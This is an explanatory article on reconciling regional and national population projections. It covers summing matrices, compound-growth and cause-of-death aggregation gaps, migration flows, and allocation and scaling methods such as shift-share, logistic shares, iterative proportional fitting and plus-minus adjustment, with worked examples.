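# Making Sub-national and Total Population Projections Add Up

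## What does it mean for population projections to add up?

A population projection calculates how many people will live in a place in future years, usually by age and sex, under stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration. National statistical offices project whole countries, and they or other public bodies also make sub-national projections for regions, counties and districts. A set of projections adds up when every total equals the sum of its parts, so that the districts sum to their region, the regions to the country, and women and men to the whole population. Census figures add up automatically because a census counts each person once, but projections add up only if the people making them ensure it. When one team projects the country and other teams project its parts, or when a single team uses a different model for each, the results almost never agree.

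Demographers usually separate projections from forecasts. In *Methods for Small Area Population Forecasts*, Wilson, Grossman and colleagues (2021) describe a projection as a calculation from chosen assumptions, plausible or not, and a forecast as the most likely future. They add that most users read projections as forecasts. The arithmetic of adding up and the methods for achieving it are the same for both.

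### Who uses the figures, and what goes wrong when they disagree

National and local projections mostly have different users. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) makes the national projections. ONS (2026) recommends them for fiscal projections and for estimating future demand for health and education services and the future cost of state pensions. The Government Actuary's Department (GAD) uses them to value pension schemes and review the National Insurance Fund, according to its *2024-based population projections* (2026).

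English councils use local projections to plan schools, health care and housing. In Wales, local projections usually provide the main population figures for the settlement that distributes money to local authorities, and in Scotland they are used in a similar funding allocation, according to an ONS comparison of the four UK countries. Wilson and colleagues mention that projections for even smaller areas are used to decide whether to build a new school or hospital and, in some countries, to redraw electoral boundaries. Pelletier and Spoorenberg (2016) report growing demand for local projections in *Projections sous-nationales de population*, a set of United Nations training slides. They point out that in a large and varied country, a national projection cannot show how much one region differs from another.

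Suppose a country has two regions, North and South. The national office projects a population of 10.6 million in ten years' time, but North's planners project 4.2 million for their region and South's planners project 6.5 million for theirs, which makes 10.7 million. If the treasury has promised every region £1,000 a head, the regions will claim £10.7 billion from a budget of £10.6 billion. The treasury could instead divide the budget in proportion to the regional projections, but the regional and national projections would still disagree. If the extra 100,000 people come entirely from South's optimism about new housing, North would lose about £39 million because of South's error.

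Public services have the same problem, though it is less visible. A health ministry that trains nurses for 10.6 million people while the regions build clinics for 10.7 million is following two conflicting plans. In *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace such conflicts to organisations in which regional teams produce the local forecasts and a central office produces the national one.

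When the ONS calls its local projections for England "consistent" with the national projection, it means that the population and the components of population change add up across all local authorities to the national figures. To achieve this, it scales the local figures before publishing them, multiplying them by a common factor.

Local projections add up to the current national projection only until that projection is replaced. The local projections that the ONS released in June 2025 match its mid-2022-based national projection. The ONS has since replaced that projection with a mid-2024-based one, which assumes lower fertility and migration, so the local figures now sum to an outdated total. In an August 2026 notice on its bulletin (ONS, 2025), the ONS announced population figures for each local authority up to 2050 as a stopgap that users had asked for. It produced them by applying scaling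 factors from the new national projection to its mid-2025 local estimates, and it warns that they are not a new set of local projections.

### How demographers project a population

The standard way to project the population of a country, or a large area within one, is the cohort-component method. A cohort is everyone born in the same year, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The projection starts from an estimate of the population by single year of age and sex, and moves it forward one year at a time. Take 1,000 women aged 30 who live in a district in mid-2026. If one dies, 60 move away and 75 other women aged 30 move in, the district has 1,014 women aged 31 in mid-2027. If women of that age have 0.1 births each per year, the 1,000 women also have 100 babies, which the demographer divides at a ratio of about 105 boys to 100 girls and adds to the population at age zero. The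 same steps apply to every other age, and the result becomes the starting point for the following year. The ONS repeats this for 25 years ahead for English local authorities and for 100 years ahead for the UK. Local projections must also account for people who move between districts, whom a national projection can ignore. Pelletier and Spoorenberg note that this internal migration is often larger than international migration.

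### Levels, hierarchies and grouped structures

A *series* is one quantity followed through time, such as the population of North in each year. Series with the same degree of detail form a *level*, so the country is one level, the regions another and the districts a third. In a *hierarchy*, each part belongs to exactly one parent. For example, each English local authority belongs to one region, and each region belongs to England.

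Sex does not fit into that scheme, because women and men live in every region. A *grouped structure* allows for this by crossing one category with another. Crossing the same two regions with two sexes gives four detailed series: North women, North men, South women and South men. These add up to two region totals, two sex totals and one grand total, making nine series in all. The region totals and the sex totals must each sum to the grand total.

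Forecasters write these relations as a single equation. Put the four detailed series in a column called **b** and all nine series in a column called **y**. The *summing matrix* **S** turns the first into the second, so that **y** = **S** **b**. The table shows **S**, with the nine series of **y** down the side and the four series of **b** along the top.

| | North women | North men | South women | South men |
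|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| North | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Women | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| North women | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North men | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| South men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row of **S** is the recipe for one series, with a 1 for every detailed series that counts towards it and a 0 for every one that does not. The first row adds all four to give the grand total. The second and third rows add up each region, and the fourth and fifth add up each sex. The last four rows copy the detailed series unchanged, so that **y** contains everything. Suppose the populations today are 2.1, 2.0, 3.0 and 2.9 million, in the order of **b**. The first five rows then give a total of 10.0 million, with 4.1 million in North, 5.9 million in South, 5.1 million women and 4.9 million men.

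The column for North women contains four 1s because a woman in North counts in the grand total, the North total, the total for women and the number of North women. Four numbers determine all nine, so anyone who forecasts all nine separately must then make the forecasts satisfy five equations, one for each total.

The number of series grows quickly in real structures. *Grouped functional time series forecasting* (Shang and Hyndman, 2016) uses death rates for Japan, its 8 regions and its 47 prefectures, each for the whole population and for each sex. This gives 168 series, of which 94 (47 prefectures times two sexes) are at the most detailed level. Each series is a curve of rates over 101 age groups. For population counts with the same breakdown, **S** would have 168 rows and 94 columns at each age, and there would be 74 adding-up equations. Rates need a different matrix, with weights in place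 of the 1s. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) shows why with US data. Deaths and exposures (the numbers of people at risk of dying) add up across census divisions, but death rates do not, because each is the ratio of deaths to exposure.

The most detailed series can be for areas created only for the calculation. National Records of Scotland projects the populations of 32 council areas, 14 health board areas, four strategic planning areas and two national parks, and the boundaries of the parks and planning areas cut across councils. The agency therefore splits the country into 42 processing units, each a whole council or part of one, and projects those. The projection for each published area is the sum of the projections for its units, so the figures for a national park are consistent with those for the councils it overlaps.

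### Base forecasts and reconciliation

A *base forecast* is a forecast of one series on its own, whether or not it agrees with the others. The table below gives invented base forecasts, in millions, for the nine series in ten years' time. The figures for the country and the two regions come from the funding example. The right-hand column shows what each series would be if we added it up from the four detailed forecasts.

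| Series | Base forecast | Sum of detailed forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10.60 | 10.55 |
| North | 4.20 | 4.18 |
| South | 6.50 | 6.37 |
| Women | 5.40 | 5.35 |
| Men | 5.25 | 5.20 |
| North women | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| North men | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| South women | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| South men | 3.15 | 3.15 |

The forecasts give four different totals for one country's future population. The direct forecast is 10.60 million, while the regions sum to 10.70 million, the sexes to 10.65 million and the detailed series to 10.55 million. None of the nine forecasts looks unreasonable on its own.

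A set of forecasts is *coherent* when every total equals the sum of its parts, which here means that the nine numbers satisfy **y** = **S** **b**. The left-hand column of the table is incoherent and the right-hand column is coherent. *Reconciliation* adjusts existing base forecasts to make them coherent. OTexts' *Mapping matrices*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, divides the process into two steps. The first uses the base forecasts to produce a revised figure for each detailed series. The second multiplies those figures by **S**, which guarantees that the results add up regardless of how the first step was done. Reconciliation methods therefore differ only in how they produce the detailed figures.

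The guarantee covers arithmetic and nothing else. Anyone can write down four absurd numbers, multiply them by **S** and get nine coherent forecasts.

### Two meanings of "coherent"

Statisticians who work on reconciliation use "coherence" in this sense. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization* (Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, 2019) defines it as the requirement that forecasts of the most detailed series add up exactly to the forecasts of the aggregates.

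Many mortality researchers use "coherent" to mean that forecasts for similar populations do not diverge, rather than that they add up. If a forecaster extrapolates death rates separately for two similar populations, a small difference between the past trends can carry the forecasts further and further apart. For example, if two rates start equal and one falls by 1% a year and the other by 2%, the first is about twice the second after 70 years. *Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations* (2016) objects that such divergence runs against the convergence that researchers expect and have observed. A well-known remedy, from the demographers Li and Lee, gives all the populations in a group one common trend and lets each population's departures from it fade over time. *Managing Mortality and Aging Risks with a Time-Varying Lee–Carter Model* calls forecasts of this kind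 "coherent (i.e., non-divergent)". The 2016 paper acknowledges that the definition varies even among demographers, and its own version also requires that the forecasts for different populations do not overlap.

Official statistics uses "coherence" in yet another sense. In its quality reports, the ONS uses the word for the degree to which data from different sources on the same topic are similar, and uses "consistent" for figures that add up.

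Adding up and not drifting apart are separate properties. The deaths in two regions can sum to the national figure every year while the death rate in one climbs to double the rate in the other. Two regions' death rates can also stay in a fixed ratio for a century while their deaths fail to sum to a separate national forecast. From here on, "coherent" means only that forecasts add up, and "non-divergent" means that they do not drift apart without limit.

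### Four families of method

Top-down methods forecast the total first, then divide it among the parts. Bottom-up methods forecast only the most detailed series and add them up to get every total. Optimal combination forecasts every series, then finds the closest set of forecasts that adds up. Compositional methods forecast each part's share of the total, using a mathematical form that makes the shares sum to one.

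In the table, a top-down method keeps the national forecast of 10.60 million and adjusts everything below it to fit; Pelletier and Spoorenberg call the national projection an "envelope" for the local ones. A bottom-up method accepts 10.55 million as the national total and discards the other five forecasts. Optimal combination can use all nine, and its answer depends on what "closest" means, which in practice depends on how much the forecaster trusts each base forecast. A compositional method might forecast that North's share of the population will fall from 41% to 40%, but it needs a total from another source to turn that share into a number of people.

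## Why do separate projections of the parts not sum to the whole?

Separate projections of the parts and the total can disagree even when they start from the same census and contain no mistakes. Part of the gap is arithmetic. Because growth compounds, a total projected at its average growth rate falls below the sum of parts projected at their own, differing rates. The rest comes from forecasters' choices, such as which years of data to use or how many migrants to expect in each region.

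### Compound growth

Suppose regions A and B each have a million people. Region A grows by 2% a year and region B does not grow, so their combined population grows by 1% in the first year. One demographer projects the regions separately, holding growth at 2% in A and zero in B. Another has only the national figures and holds growth at 1%. The table gives their results in thousands.

| Year | A | B | A + B | Nation at 1% a year | Gap | A's share of A + B |
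|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 | 2,000.0 | 2,000.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,219.0 | 1,000.0 | 2,219.0 | 2,209.2 | 9.8 | 55% |
| 30 | 1,811.4 | 1,000.0 | 2,811.4 | 2,695.7 | 115.7 | 64% |
| 100 | 7,244.6 | 1,000.0 | 8,244.6 | 5,409.6 | 2,835.0 | 88% |

After 30 years the regional projections sum to 2,811.4 thousand people, 115.7 thousand more than the national projection of 2,695.7 thousand. By then A has 64% of the people, so the two regions together are growing by 64% of 2%, or about 1.3% a year, while the national projection still assumes 1%. After a century their combined growth is nearly 1.8% a year. The growth rate of a sum moves towards the rate of its fastest-growing part because that part makes up more and more of the sum. The national demographer could match the regional total exactly by raising the national rate a little every year, but would need the regional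 figures to work out each increase.

Mathematicians call the general rule Jensen's inequality. It concerns convex functions, whose graphs bend upwards so that a straight line between any two points on the curve lies above the curve. A population that grows at rate *r* for *t* years multiplies by $f(r) = (1+r)^t$, which is convex in *r* when *t* is more than one year. If *w* is A's share of the starting population, then

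$$
w\,f(r_A) + (1-w)\,f(r_B) \;\ge\; f\big(w\,r_A + (1-w)\,r_B\big).
$$

The left side is the growth factor of the summed regions, and the right side is the growth factor of a nation that keeps growing at its average rate. Over 30 years, these are 1.4057 and 1.3478. Their difference, multiplied by two million people, is the gap in the table.

The regional projections sum to the national one only if both regions grow at the same rate. Doubling the difference between the growth rates roughly quadruples the gap. If A grew by 3% a year and B shrank by 1%, the national average would still be 1%, but the gap after 30 years would be 471 thousand. The regional projections also sum to more than the national one when the population is shrinking. If A lost 2% a year and B stayed the same size, the regions would sum to 1,545 thousand after 30 years, while a nation shrinking by 1% a year would have 1,479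 thousand.

The effect matters most in countries whose regions differ greatly. Kunte and Damani measured it for India in *Aggregation underestimates growth*. Their model projects twelve age groups forward from the 2011 census. They ran it once for the whole country with average birth and death rates, then again for each of the 35 states and union territories, using local rates where they had them. The state projections summed to 1,611 million people in 2050, against 1,578 million from the national run. Most of the extra growth came from a few places. Uttar Pradesh and Bihar grew from 304 million people to 569 million in 50 years, which raised their share of the country's population from about a quarter to about a third.

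Kunte and Damani report that the sum of the state projections exceeds the national projection by 1% after 20 years, 5% after 50 and 25% after 100. These figures are close to the differences in growth since 2011, in percentage points. Over the century, the national projection grows by 30.7% and the sum of the states by 55.1%, so the sum is about 19% larger than the national total. Even that gap depends heavily on the model's assumption that fertility stops falling after 2021. This lets growth in the high-fertility states keep compounding, although Kunte and Damani expect fertility there to keep declining for a long time. Their model also leaves out migration between states. They point out that Jensen's inequality gives a clear answer only when the parts do not affect one another. Once people move between the parts, the sum may be larger or smaller than the national figure.

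In preliminary results, K.C., Speringer and Wurzer (2017), of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, also found a larger future population for India when they allowed for differences between places. Other ways of splitting a population can lower the total. IIASA's *Accounting for diversity in population projections*, on later work by the same team, recommends including education in projections, partly because education reduces population growth. The daughters of women with little schooling may finish secondary school and have fewer children, so the group with the highest fertility can shrink instead of making up a growing share of the population.

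### Causes of death

Death rates for different causes have the same exposure as their denominator, so they sum to the death rate from all causes, unlike death rates for different regions. However, separate forecasts for each cause usually do not sum to the forecast for all causes. Nigri, Shang and Ungolo (2026), in *A Dirichlet-Multinomial-Poisson framework*, note that the sum can be too high or too low, but that it often implies more deaths than the all-cause forecast.

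The demographer John Wilmoth explained the pessimism in 1995. Boumezoued, Coulomb and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Forecasting Cause-of-Death Mortality*, restate his argument for the Society of Actuaries with an invented example. In 2007 one cause kills 70 people and another kills 30. By 2017 each kills 50, so total deaths are still 100. In logarithms, deaths from the first cause have fallen by 3.4% a year and deaths from the second have risen by 5.1% a year, while the total has not changed. Continuing each trend gives this:

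| Year | Falling cause | Rising cause | Sum of causes | All-cause trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 2027 | 35.7 | 83.3 | 119.0 | 100 |
| 2037 | 25.5 | 138.9 | 164.4 | 100 |

Deaths from the falling cause can drop by at most the 50 that remain, whereas deaths from the rising cause can grow without limit. Eventually almost all deaths come from the rising cause, and the total grows at close to 5.1% a year.

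Wilmoth's proof compares the two forecasts by taking their ratio. If cause *i* accounts for a share $p_i$ of deaths at the start and has the trend $\Delta_i$, and the all-cause trend is $\Delta$, the ratio of the summed forecast to the all-cause forecast after *t* years is

$$
M_t = \sum_i p_i\, e^{(\Delta_i - \Delta)t}.
$$

His first theorem is that this ratio is above one at every future date exactly when $\sum_i p_i(\Delta_i - \Delta)$ is positive. In the example the sum is half of −3.4% plus half of 5.1%, or about 0.9%, so the forecasts part immediately. His second theorem is that the ratio is always above one if the forecaster uses the average past change in the logarithm as the trend. (The exception is when every cause has the same trend.)

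The projections don't match because, on a logarithmic scale, the all-cause trend is a straight line, while the sum of the two causes' trends curves upwards. Both are 100 in 2007 and 2017, but the sum is lower between those years (97.9 in 2012) and higher after 2017.

The decline in total deaths can slow even when deaths from every cause keep falling at a constant rate. If two causes start out equal and fall by 3% and 1% a year, total deaths fall by 2% a year at first, but by only about 1.5% a year after 50 years, when most of the remaining deaths come from the slower one. Wilmoth (2005), in *Overview and Discussion of the Social Security Mortality Projections*, found this slowdown built into the official projections for US Social Security. The program's trustees had set 70 constant long-run rates of decline, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes and seven causes, and the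 decline in total mortality slowed from year to year because the mix of causes changed. An expert panel that reviewed the projections, and included Wilmoth, thought a gradual slowdown was reasonable but recommended projecting all causes together. Wilmoth argued that the trustees should state the slowdown as an explicit assumption.

In data for the United States, the pessimism of cause-by-cause forecasts comes mostly from drug deaths. Boumezoued and colleagues used a version of the Lee–Carter model, a standard method in which a single index drives the logarithms of death rates at all ages and is extended along a straight line. When they forecast eleven causes separately, women's life expectancy at birth fell by 0.1 months a year, but when they forecast all causes together, it rose by 0.5 months a year. At age 60 the gains were nearly the same, 0.4 and 0.5 months. The difference at birth came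 from drug deaths among younger people, which had risen quickly during the opioid crisis and which the model projected to keep rising. *Joint Models for Cause-of-Death Mortality in Multiple Populations* (2021) reports the same pattern with a different kind of model, and its total moves closer to the all-cause forecast when the drug forecast is lowered on the assumption that the crisis ends.

The effect can carry over into population totals. *Projections of Global Mortality and Burden of Disease from 2002 to 2030* combined its own mortality projections, built from separate causes of death, with the United Nations' fertility assumptions. It projected 7.1 billion people for 2015, compared with the UN's 7.2 billion, because its adult death rates were somewhat higher.

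According to *Modelling cause of death mortality and the impact of cause elimination*, Wilmoth proved his result for particular models, including Lee–Carter, and other models can avoid it. In *Coherent forecasting of multiple-decrement life tables*, Oeppen responded to Wilmoth's result with a compositional method, which forecasts how a fixed number of deaths divides among the causes.

### Migration that does not cancel

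Everyone who moves between regions of a country leaves one region and arrives in another, so net internal migration (arrivals minus departures) must sum to zero across all regions. If planners project each region's net figure separately, the figures may not sum to zero. For example, planners in one region may expect to keep their young adults while planners in the next expect the same young adults to arrive, so the two projections together count them twice.

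Constant net migration rates cause the same problem, even if the flows cancel at the start. Suppose A and B each have a million people and A gains 10 thousand people a year from B, so A's net rate is +1% and B's is −1%. Thirty years later, when A has 1,811.4 thousand people and B still has a million, the same rates give A a gain of 18.1 thousand and B a loss of 10 thousand. The projection therefore adds 8.1 thousand people who don't exist in that year alone, and their projected births add more in later years.

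Demographers can avoid this by projecting flows between pairs of regions, applying a departure rate to the region that people leave and adding the same people to the region where they arrive. If 2% of A's residents move to B each year, the 36.2 thousand people who leave A in year 30 are the 36.2 thousand who arrive in B. This takes a lot of data, because a country with 300 districts has 89,700 possible flows, each of which also varies by age and sex, and most of them involve very few people. Any method has to deal with these small flows somehow if its components of change are to add up, as those for English local authorities do. Unlike net migration between regions, which must sum to zero, the regional figures for international migration must sum to the national assumption.

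### Different data, methods and judgements

Forecasters often cannot use the same data for the total and its parts. The US trustees had total death rates for the whole twentieth century, but their data on causes of death began only in 1979. *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health* uses total death rates from the United Nations for 1970 to 2019, but deaths by cause from the World Health Organization for 2000 to 2019. Detailed data can also contain trends that are not real. Richards, in *A lost cause*, gives the example of England and Wales, where officials changed how they coded causes of death in 1984 and 1993. These changes moved deaths from one cause to another, which altered the trends for single causes but not the total.

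Even with identical data, the estimated trend depends on how it is measured. Wilmoth compares two common ways to measure the decline in death rates. The slope method fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the yearly rates, and the endpoint method uses only the first and last years. For Americans aged 65 and over between 1950 and 2000, the slope method gives a decline of 0.98% a year and the endpoint method gives 0.84%. The endpoint figure is lower because progress at the oldest ages stalled in the 1990s. If both trends are extended for 75 years, the endpoint method gives death rates about 11% higher. The choice of years also matters. At the same ages, death rates fell by an average of 0.56% a year in the first half of the twentieth century and 0.91% in the second half.

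Experts then add their own judgement. For life expectancy at birth in the United States in 2070, the trustees' 2003 assumptions implied 82.9 years, while expert panels recommended 85.2 in 1999 and 84.4 in 2003. Some of the trustees' detailed assumptions were hard to trace. For example, they expected cancer death rates at ages 65 to 84 to fall by 0.5% a year, although these rates had risen for both men and women between 1979 and 1999, and Wilmoth could not find where the figure came from.

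Over a short horizon, these differences can far outweigh the effect of compounding. Kunte and Damani list several projections of India's population in 2026, including 1,475 million from the World Bank, 1,430 million from the UN and 1,340 million in a projection they attribute to India's census. Their own projections were 1,394 million with separate states and 1,390 million without. The agencies' figures therefore differed by up to 135 million people, compared with 4 million between the two runs.

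### When separate forecasts do add up

Suppose North grew by 10 thousand people last year and 20 thousand this year, while South grew by 10 thousand and then 4 thousand. The country therefore grew by 20 thousand and then 24 thousand. Forecasters could predict next year's growth by repeating the latest figure or by averaging the two years to smooth out noise.

| Growth (thousands) | Last year | This year | Forecast: repeat latest | Forecast: average |
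|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| South | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Country | 20 | 24 | 24 | 22 |

If everyone repeats the latest figure, the regional forecasts sum to 24 thousand, which matches the national forecast. If everyone takes the average, they sum to 22 thousand, which also matches. But if North's planners see a boom and repeat the latest figure, while South's planners see noise and take the average, the regional forecasts sum to 27 thousand, which matches neither national forecast.

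Separate forecasts add up to the total when every forecaster applies the same linear rule with the same weights. A linear rule multiplies each past value by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the weights are the same for every series, adding the regions before or after applying the rule gives the same total. A straight line fitted by least squares to the population itself meets this condition if everyone uses the same years, because the weights depend only on the dates. A constant percentage growth rate does not meet it, and neither does a straight line fitted to logarithms, since the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. When forecasting software chooses the best amount of smoothing for each series, the weights differ between series, so those forecasts do not add up either.

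Villegas, Bajekal and Haberman (2023), in *On the Decomposition of Mortality Models into Causes of Death*, found a way to meet the condition for causes of death. They divide the change in deaths from each cause by the number of deaths from all causes, adjusting for changes in the exposed population. In the example with two causes, the contributions are a fall of 20 out of 100 and a rise of 20 out of 100, so they cancel and the total does not change. They fit the same linear model of age, year and year of birth to every cause, giving each age and year the same weight for every cause. They prove that the estimates for the causes then sum exactly to the estimates from a model of all deaths. They applied the method to US deaths at ages 20 to 89 between 1959 and 2019.

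### Agreement and accuracy

Projections that add up are not necessarily more accurate than ones that don't. A linear rule would make the projections for A and B sum to the national projection. A gained 20 thousand people in its first year, so the rule adds 20 thousand a year to A, nothing to B and 20 thousand a year to the nation. After 30 years, the sum of the regional projections and the national projection are both 2,600 thousand people. If A in fact keeps growing by 2% a year, both totals are 211.4 thousand too low, and the regional projections that did not sum to the national one were exactly right.

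If A instead gains a steady 20 thousand people a year, the true total is 2,600 thousand. The compounded regional projections are 211.4 thousand too high, and the national projection is 95.7 thousand too high. The national figure is closer in this case, although it uses less information. Scaling the regions down to match it would remove the disagreement but leave the error of 95.7 thousand.

There is little evidence that forecasting deaths by cause improves projections of total mortality. Villegas and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that it does not significantly improve accuracy, and the 2003 panel on Social Security also saw no evidence of a gain. Smoking may be an exception. *Trends in causes of death in low-mortality countries* (2014) concludes that forecasters can improve mortality projections by allowing for the distorting effects of smoking. Deaths from smoking reflect smoking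 habits decades earlier, so a forecaster who knows how many people have stopped smoking can anticipate a fall in death rates that the past trend in total deaths does not yet show.

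## How is a national total divided among local areas?

A top-down projection needs a rule for dividing the national population among local areas. A demographer can give each area a fixed share, let the shares follow their past trends, or project every area in full and scale the results to match the national total.

### Fixed and trending shares

The simplest rule gives each area the same share of the national total that it had at the last census. A province with 10% of the people at that census gets 10% of the national total in every later year, so every province grows at the national rate. *Methods for Calculating 5-Year Age Group Population Estimates by Sex* (Leddy 2013) describes this and other rules that the US Census Bureau used to make the populations of provinces and districts in other countries add up to its national projections. The Bureau's version of the constant-share rule also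 gives each province the national mix of ages, so a university town and a retirement town would get the same proportion of 80-year-olds.

The shift-share method extends the trend in each share along a straight line. If a province had 10% of the people in 2000 and 11% in 2010, it gets 12% in 2020 and 13% in 2030. With shares $s_1$ and $s_2$ at censuses in years $t_1$ and $t_2$, the share in year $t$ is

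$$
s_t = s_2 + (t - t_2)\,\frac{s_2 - s_1}{t_2 - t_1}.
$$

Local shares of the national population sum to one at both censuses, so they still sum to one when each is extended along a straight line. But if a province's share falls from 4% to 2% between censuses ten years apart, its projected population is zero after ten more years and negative after that. Leddy advises limiting growth rates in such cases, for example to between −1% and 5% a year.

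The logistic method avoids negative populations by moving each area's share, $s$, along an S-shaped curve between a lower and an upper limit. If the limits are 0 and 1, the method assumes that the odds, $s/(1-s)$, which are the ratio of the area's population to that of the rest of the country, change by the same percentage every year. For example, if an area starts with a 50% share and its odds grow by 2% a year, the odds rise from 1 to 1.81 after 30 years, which is a share of 64.4%. The share can approach 100% but never reach it. With more than two areas, the logistic shares generally don't sum to one, so the Bureau scales the results to the national total.

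The table applies these rules to regions A and B from the compound growth example. A grows by 2% a year, B stays at a million, and the national projection reaches 2,695.7 thousand people after 30 years. The trending methods also need past data, so the example assumes that the regions grew at the same rates over the previous ten years, which raised A's share from 45.1% to 50%.

| Rule | A's share after 30 years | A (thousands) | B (thousands) |
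|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 50.0% | 1,347.8 | 1,347.8 |
| Shift-share | 64.8% | 1,746.9 | 948.8 |
| Logistic share | 64.4% | 1,736.8 | 958.9 |
| Separate projections, then scaling | 64.4% | 1,736.8 | 958.9 |

The constant-share rule gives A 389 thousand fewer people than the logistic rule, and B 389 thousand more, because it does not account for the difference in growth. Shift-share is close to the logistic result after 30 years, but it gives A more than 100% of the population after 102 years. The last two rows match because steady growth of 2% in A and none in B makes the ratio of A to B grow by 2% a year, as the logistic method assumes.

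### Scaling local projections

The last row of the table uses much more information than the others. The demographer projects each region in full and then multiplies every result by the national total divided by the sum of the regions. For A and B the factor is

$$
\frac{2{,}695.7}{2{,}811.4} = 0.9589,
$$

which turns 1,811.4 thousand into 1,736.8 thousand and 1,000 thousand into 958.9 thousand. Scaling keeps the ratio between the regions and changes everyone by the same percentage. It is also the least-squares solution when each squared change is divided by the region's projected size.

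Cutting both regions by the same percentage is not necessarily fair. The two totals differ because A's growth compounds, yet scaling takes 41 thousand people from B, which had no growth. It lowers A's annual growth from 2% to 1.86% and B's from zero to −0.14%. The scaling factor doesn't show which region's projection is wrong. If planners trust their figure for B and doubt the one for A, they could leave B at a million and cut A to 1,695.7 thousand, which would also add up.

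National projections usually give a figure for each age and sex, and a single factor for the whole population will not match all of them. Each group therefore needs its own factor. If the local projections add up to 2% too many 20-year-old women and 3% too few 80-year-old women, the factors for those groups are about 0.98 and 1.03, and they apply to every district. The effect on a district's total depends on the age and sex of its residents, so the adjustment may lower a university town's total and raise a retirement town's.

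### Matching area totals and age totals together

Sometimes planners have already set the total population for each area, and the figures must match those totals as well as the national total for each age group. Scaling the figures to match one set of totals then disturbs the match with the other. Iterative proportional fitting, also called repeated raking, scales to each set in turn until the figures match both.

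In this example, a country has two areas, North and South, and two age groups. The census counts 4.1 million people in North and 5.9 million in South. The national projection has 8.3 million people under 65 and 2.3 million aged 65 and over. Planners have agreed on totals of 4.2 million for North and 6.4 million for South.

| Step | North, under 65 | North, 65+ | South, under 65 | South, 65+ | All under 65 | All 65+ | All North | All South |
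|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 3,300.0 | 800.0 | 4,900.0 | 1,000.0 | 8,200.0 | 1,800.0 | 4,100.0 | 5,900.0 |
| Round 1, fit ages | 3,340.2 | 1,022.2 | 4,959.8 | 1,277.8 | 8,300.0 | 2,300.0 | 4,362.5 | 6,237.5 |
| Round 1, fit areas | 3,215.8 | 984.2 | 5,088.9 | 1,311.1 | 8,304.8 | 2,295.2 | 4,200.0 | 6,400.0 |
| Round 2, fit ages | 3,214.0 | 986.2 | 5,086.0 | 1,313.8 | 8,300.0 | 2,300.0 | 4,200.2 | 6,399.8 |
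| Round 2, fit areas | 3,213.8 | 986.2 | 5,086.2 | 1,313.8 | 8,300.0 | 2,300.0 | 4,200.0 | 6,400.0 |

Round 1 first multiplies the number of people under 65 in each area by 8,300/8,200, or 1.012, and the number of older people by 2,300/1,800, or 1.278. The age totals now match, but North has 162.5 thousand people too many. The round then multiplies the North figures by 4,200/4,362.5, or 0.963, and the South figures by 6,400/6,237.5, or 1.026. The area totals now match, but the age totals are off by 4.8 thousand. After the second round, the age totals are off by about six people.

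The two sets of totals must have the same sum, or the steps will never settle. Here both sum to 10,600 thousand.

Multiplying whole rows and columns preserves the relative difference between the areas' age ratios in the census. North started with 4.1 younger people for every older one and South with 4.9, so North's ratio was 84% of South's. In the final row the ratios are 3.3 and 3.9, and North's is still 84% of South's. The result of iterative proportional fitting therefore won't show whether pensioners have been moving to North since the census. A cell that starts at zero also stays at zero.

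Leddy applies the procedure to up to 34 age and sex groups in each area and finds four rounds sufficient. The Bureau then rounds the results to whole people while keeping the totals unchanged. For each figure, it rounds the running total and subtracts the number of people already assigned. If three districts have 10.4, 10.4 and 10.2 people, rounding each figure separately gives 10 each, or 30 people, one fewer than the total of 31. The running totals of 10.4, 20.8 and 31.0 round to 10, 21 and 31, so the districts get 10, 11 and 10.

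### Why one factor fails for net migration

Births, deaths and populations are never negative, but net migration often is, so multiplying every area's figure by the same factor can distort it. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Population Estimates* (2009) has an example with three figures, 30, −50 and 30, which sum to 10 but must sum to 15. If these were the net migration of three areas, multiplying each by 1.5 would give 45, −75 and 45. The total would be right, but the area that was losing 50 people would now lose 75, even though the country is gaining more migrants. If the required total were −10, the factor would be −1 and every gain would become a loss. If the original figures summed to zero, no factor could produce any other total.

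The Bureau uses two factors instead, one for gains and one for losses. If the figures $n_i$ sum to $n$ and must sum to $N$, the factors are

$$
1 + \frac{N-n}{\sum_i |n_i|} \quad\text{for gains, and}\quad 1 - \frac{N-n}{\sum_i |n_i|} \quad\text{for losses.}
$$

In the example, the absolute values of the three figures sum to 110, so the gains are multiplied by 1 + 5/110, or 1.045, and the loss by 1 − 5/110, or 0.955. The results, in whole numbers that sum to 15, are 31, −47 and 31. When every figure is positive, the formula reduces to ordinary scaling.

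This "plus-minus" adjustment fails when the change is large. Suppose the three figures must sum to 130. The factor for gains is then 2.09 and the factor for losses is −0.09, which turns the loss of 50 into a gain of 4.5. With these factors, a larger loss would become a larger gain. Schroeder and Pittenger (1983), in *A Technique for Making More Accurate Projections of Migration Age Detail*, describe the same problem when demographers adjust net migration rates across age groups. They also object that, unless the adjustment fails in this way, no rate can change sign. A county that loses young adults in a recession may attract them in a boom.

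An alternative to the plus-minus method gives each population a typical age pattern of arrivals and another of departures, then scales both to reach the required net total. In a test on US counties, it reproduced the ages of migrants better than the plus-minus method did.

Arrivals and departures are both positive, so an office with data on each can scale them separately. However, a small change in either can have a large effect on the difference between them. If 1,000 people arrive in a district and 900 leave, raising arrivals by 10% doubles the net gain from 100 to 200.

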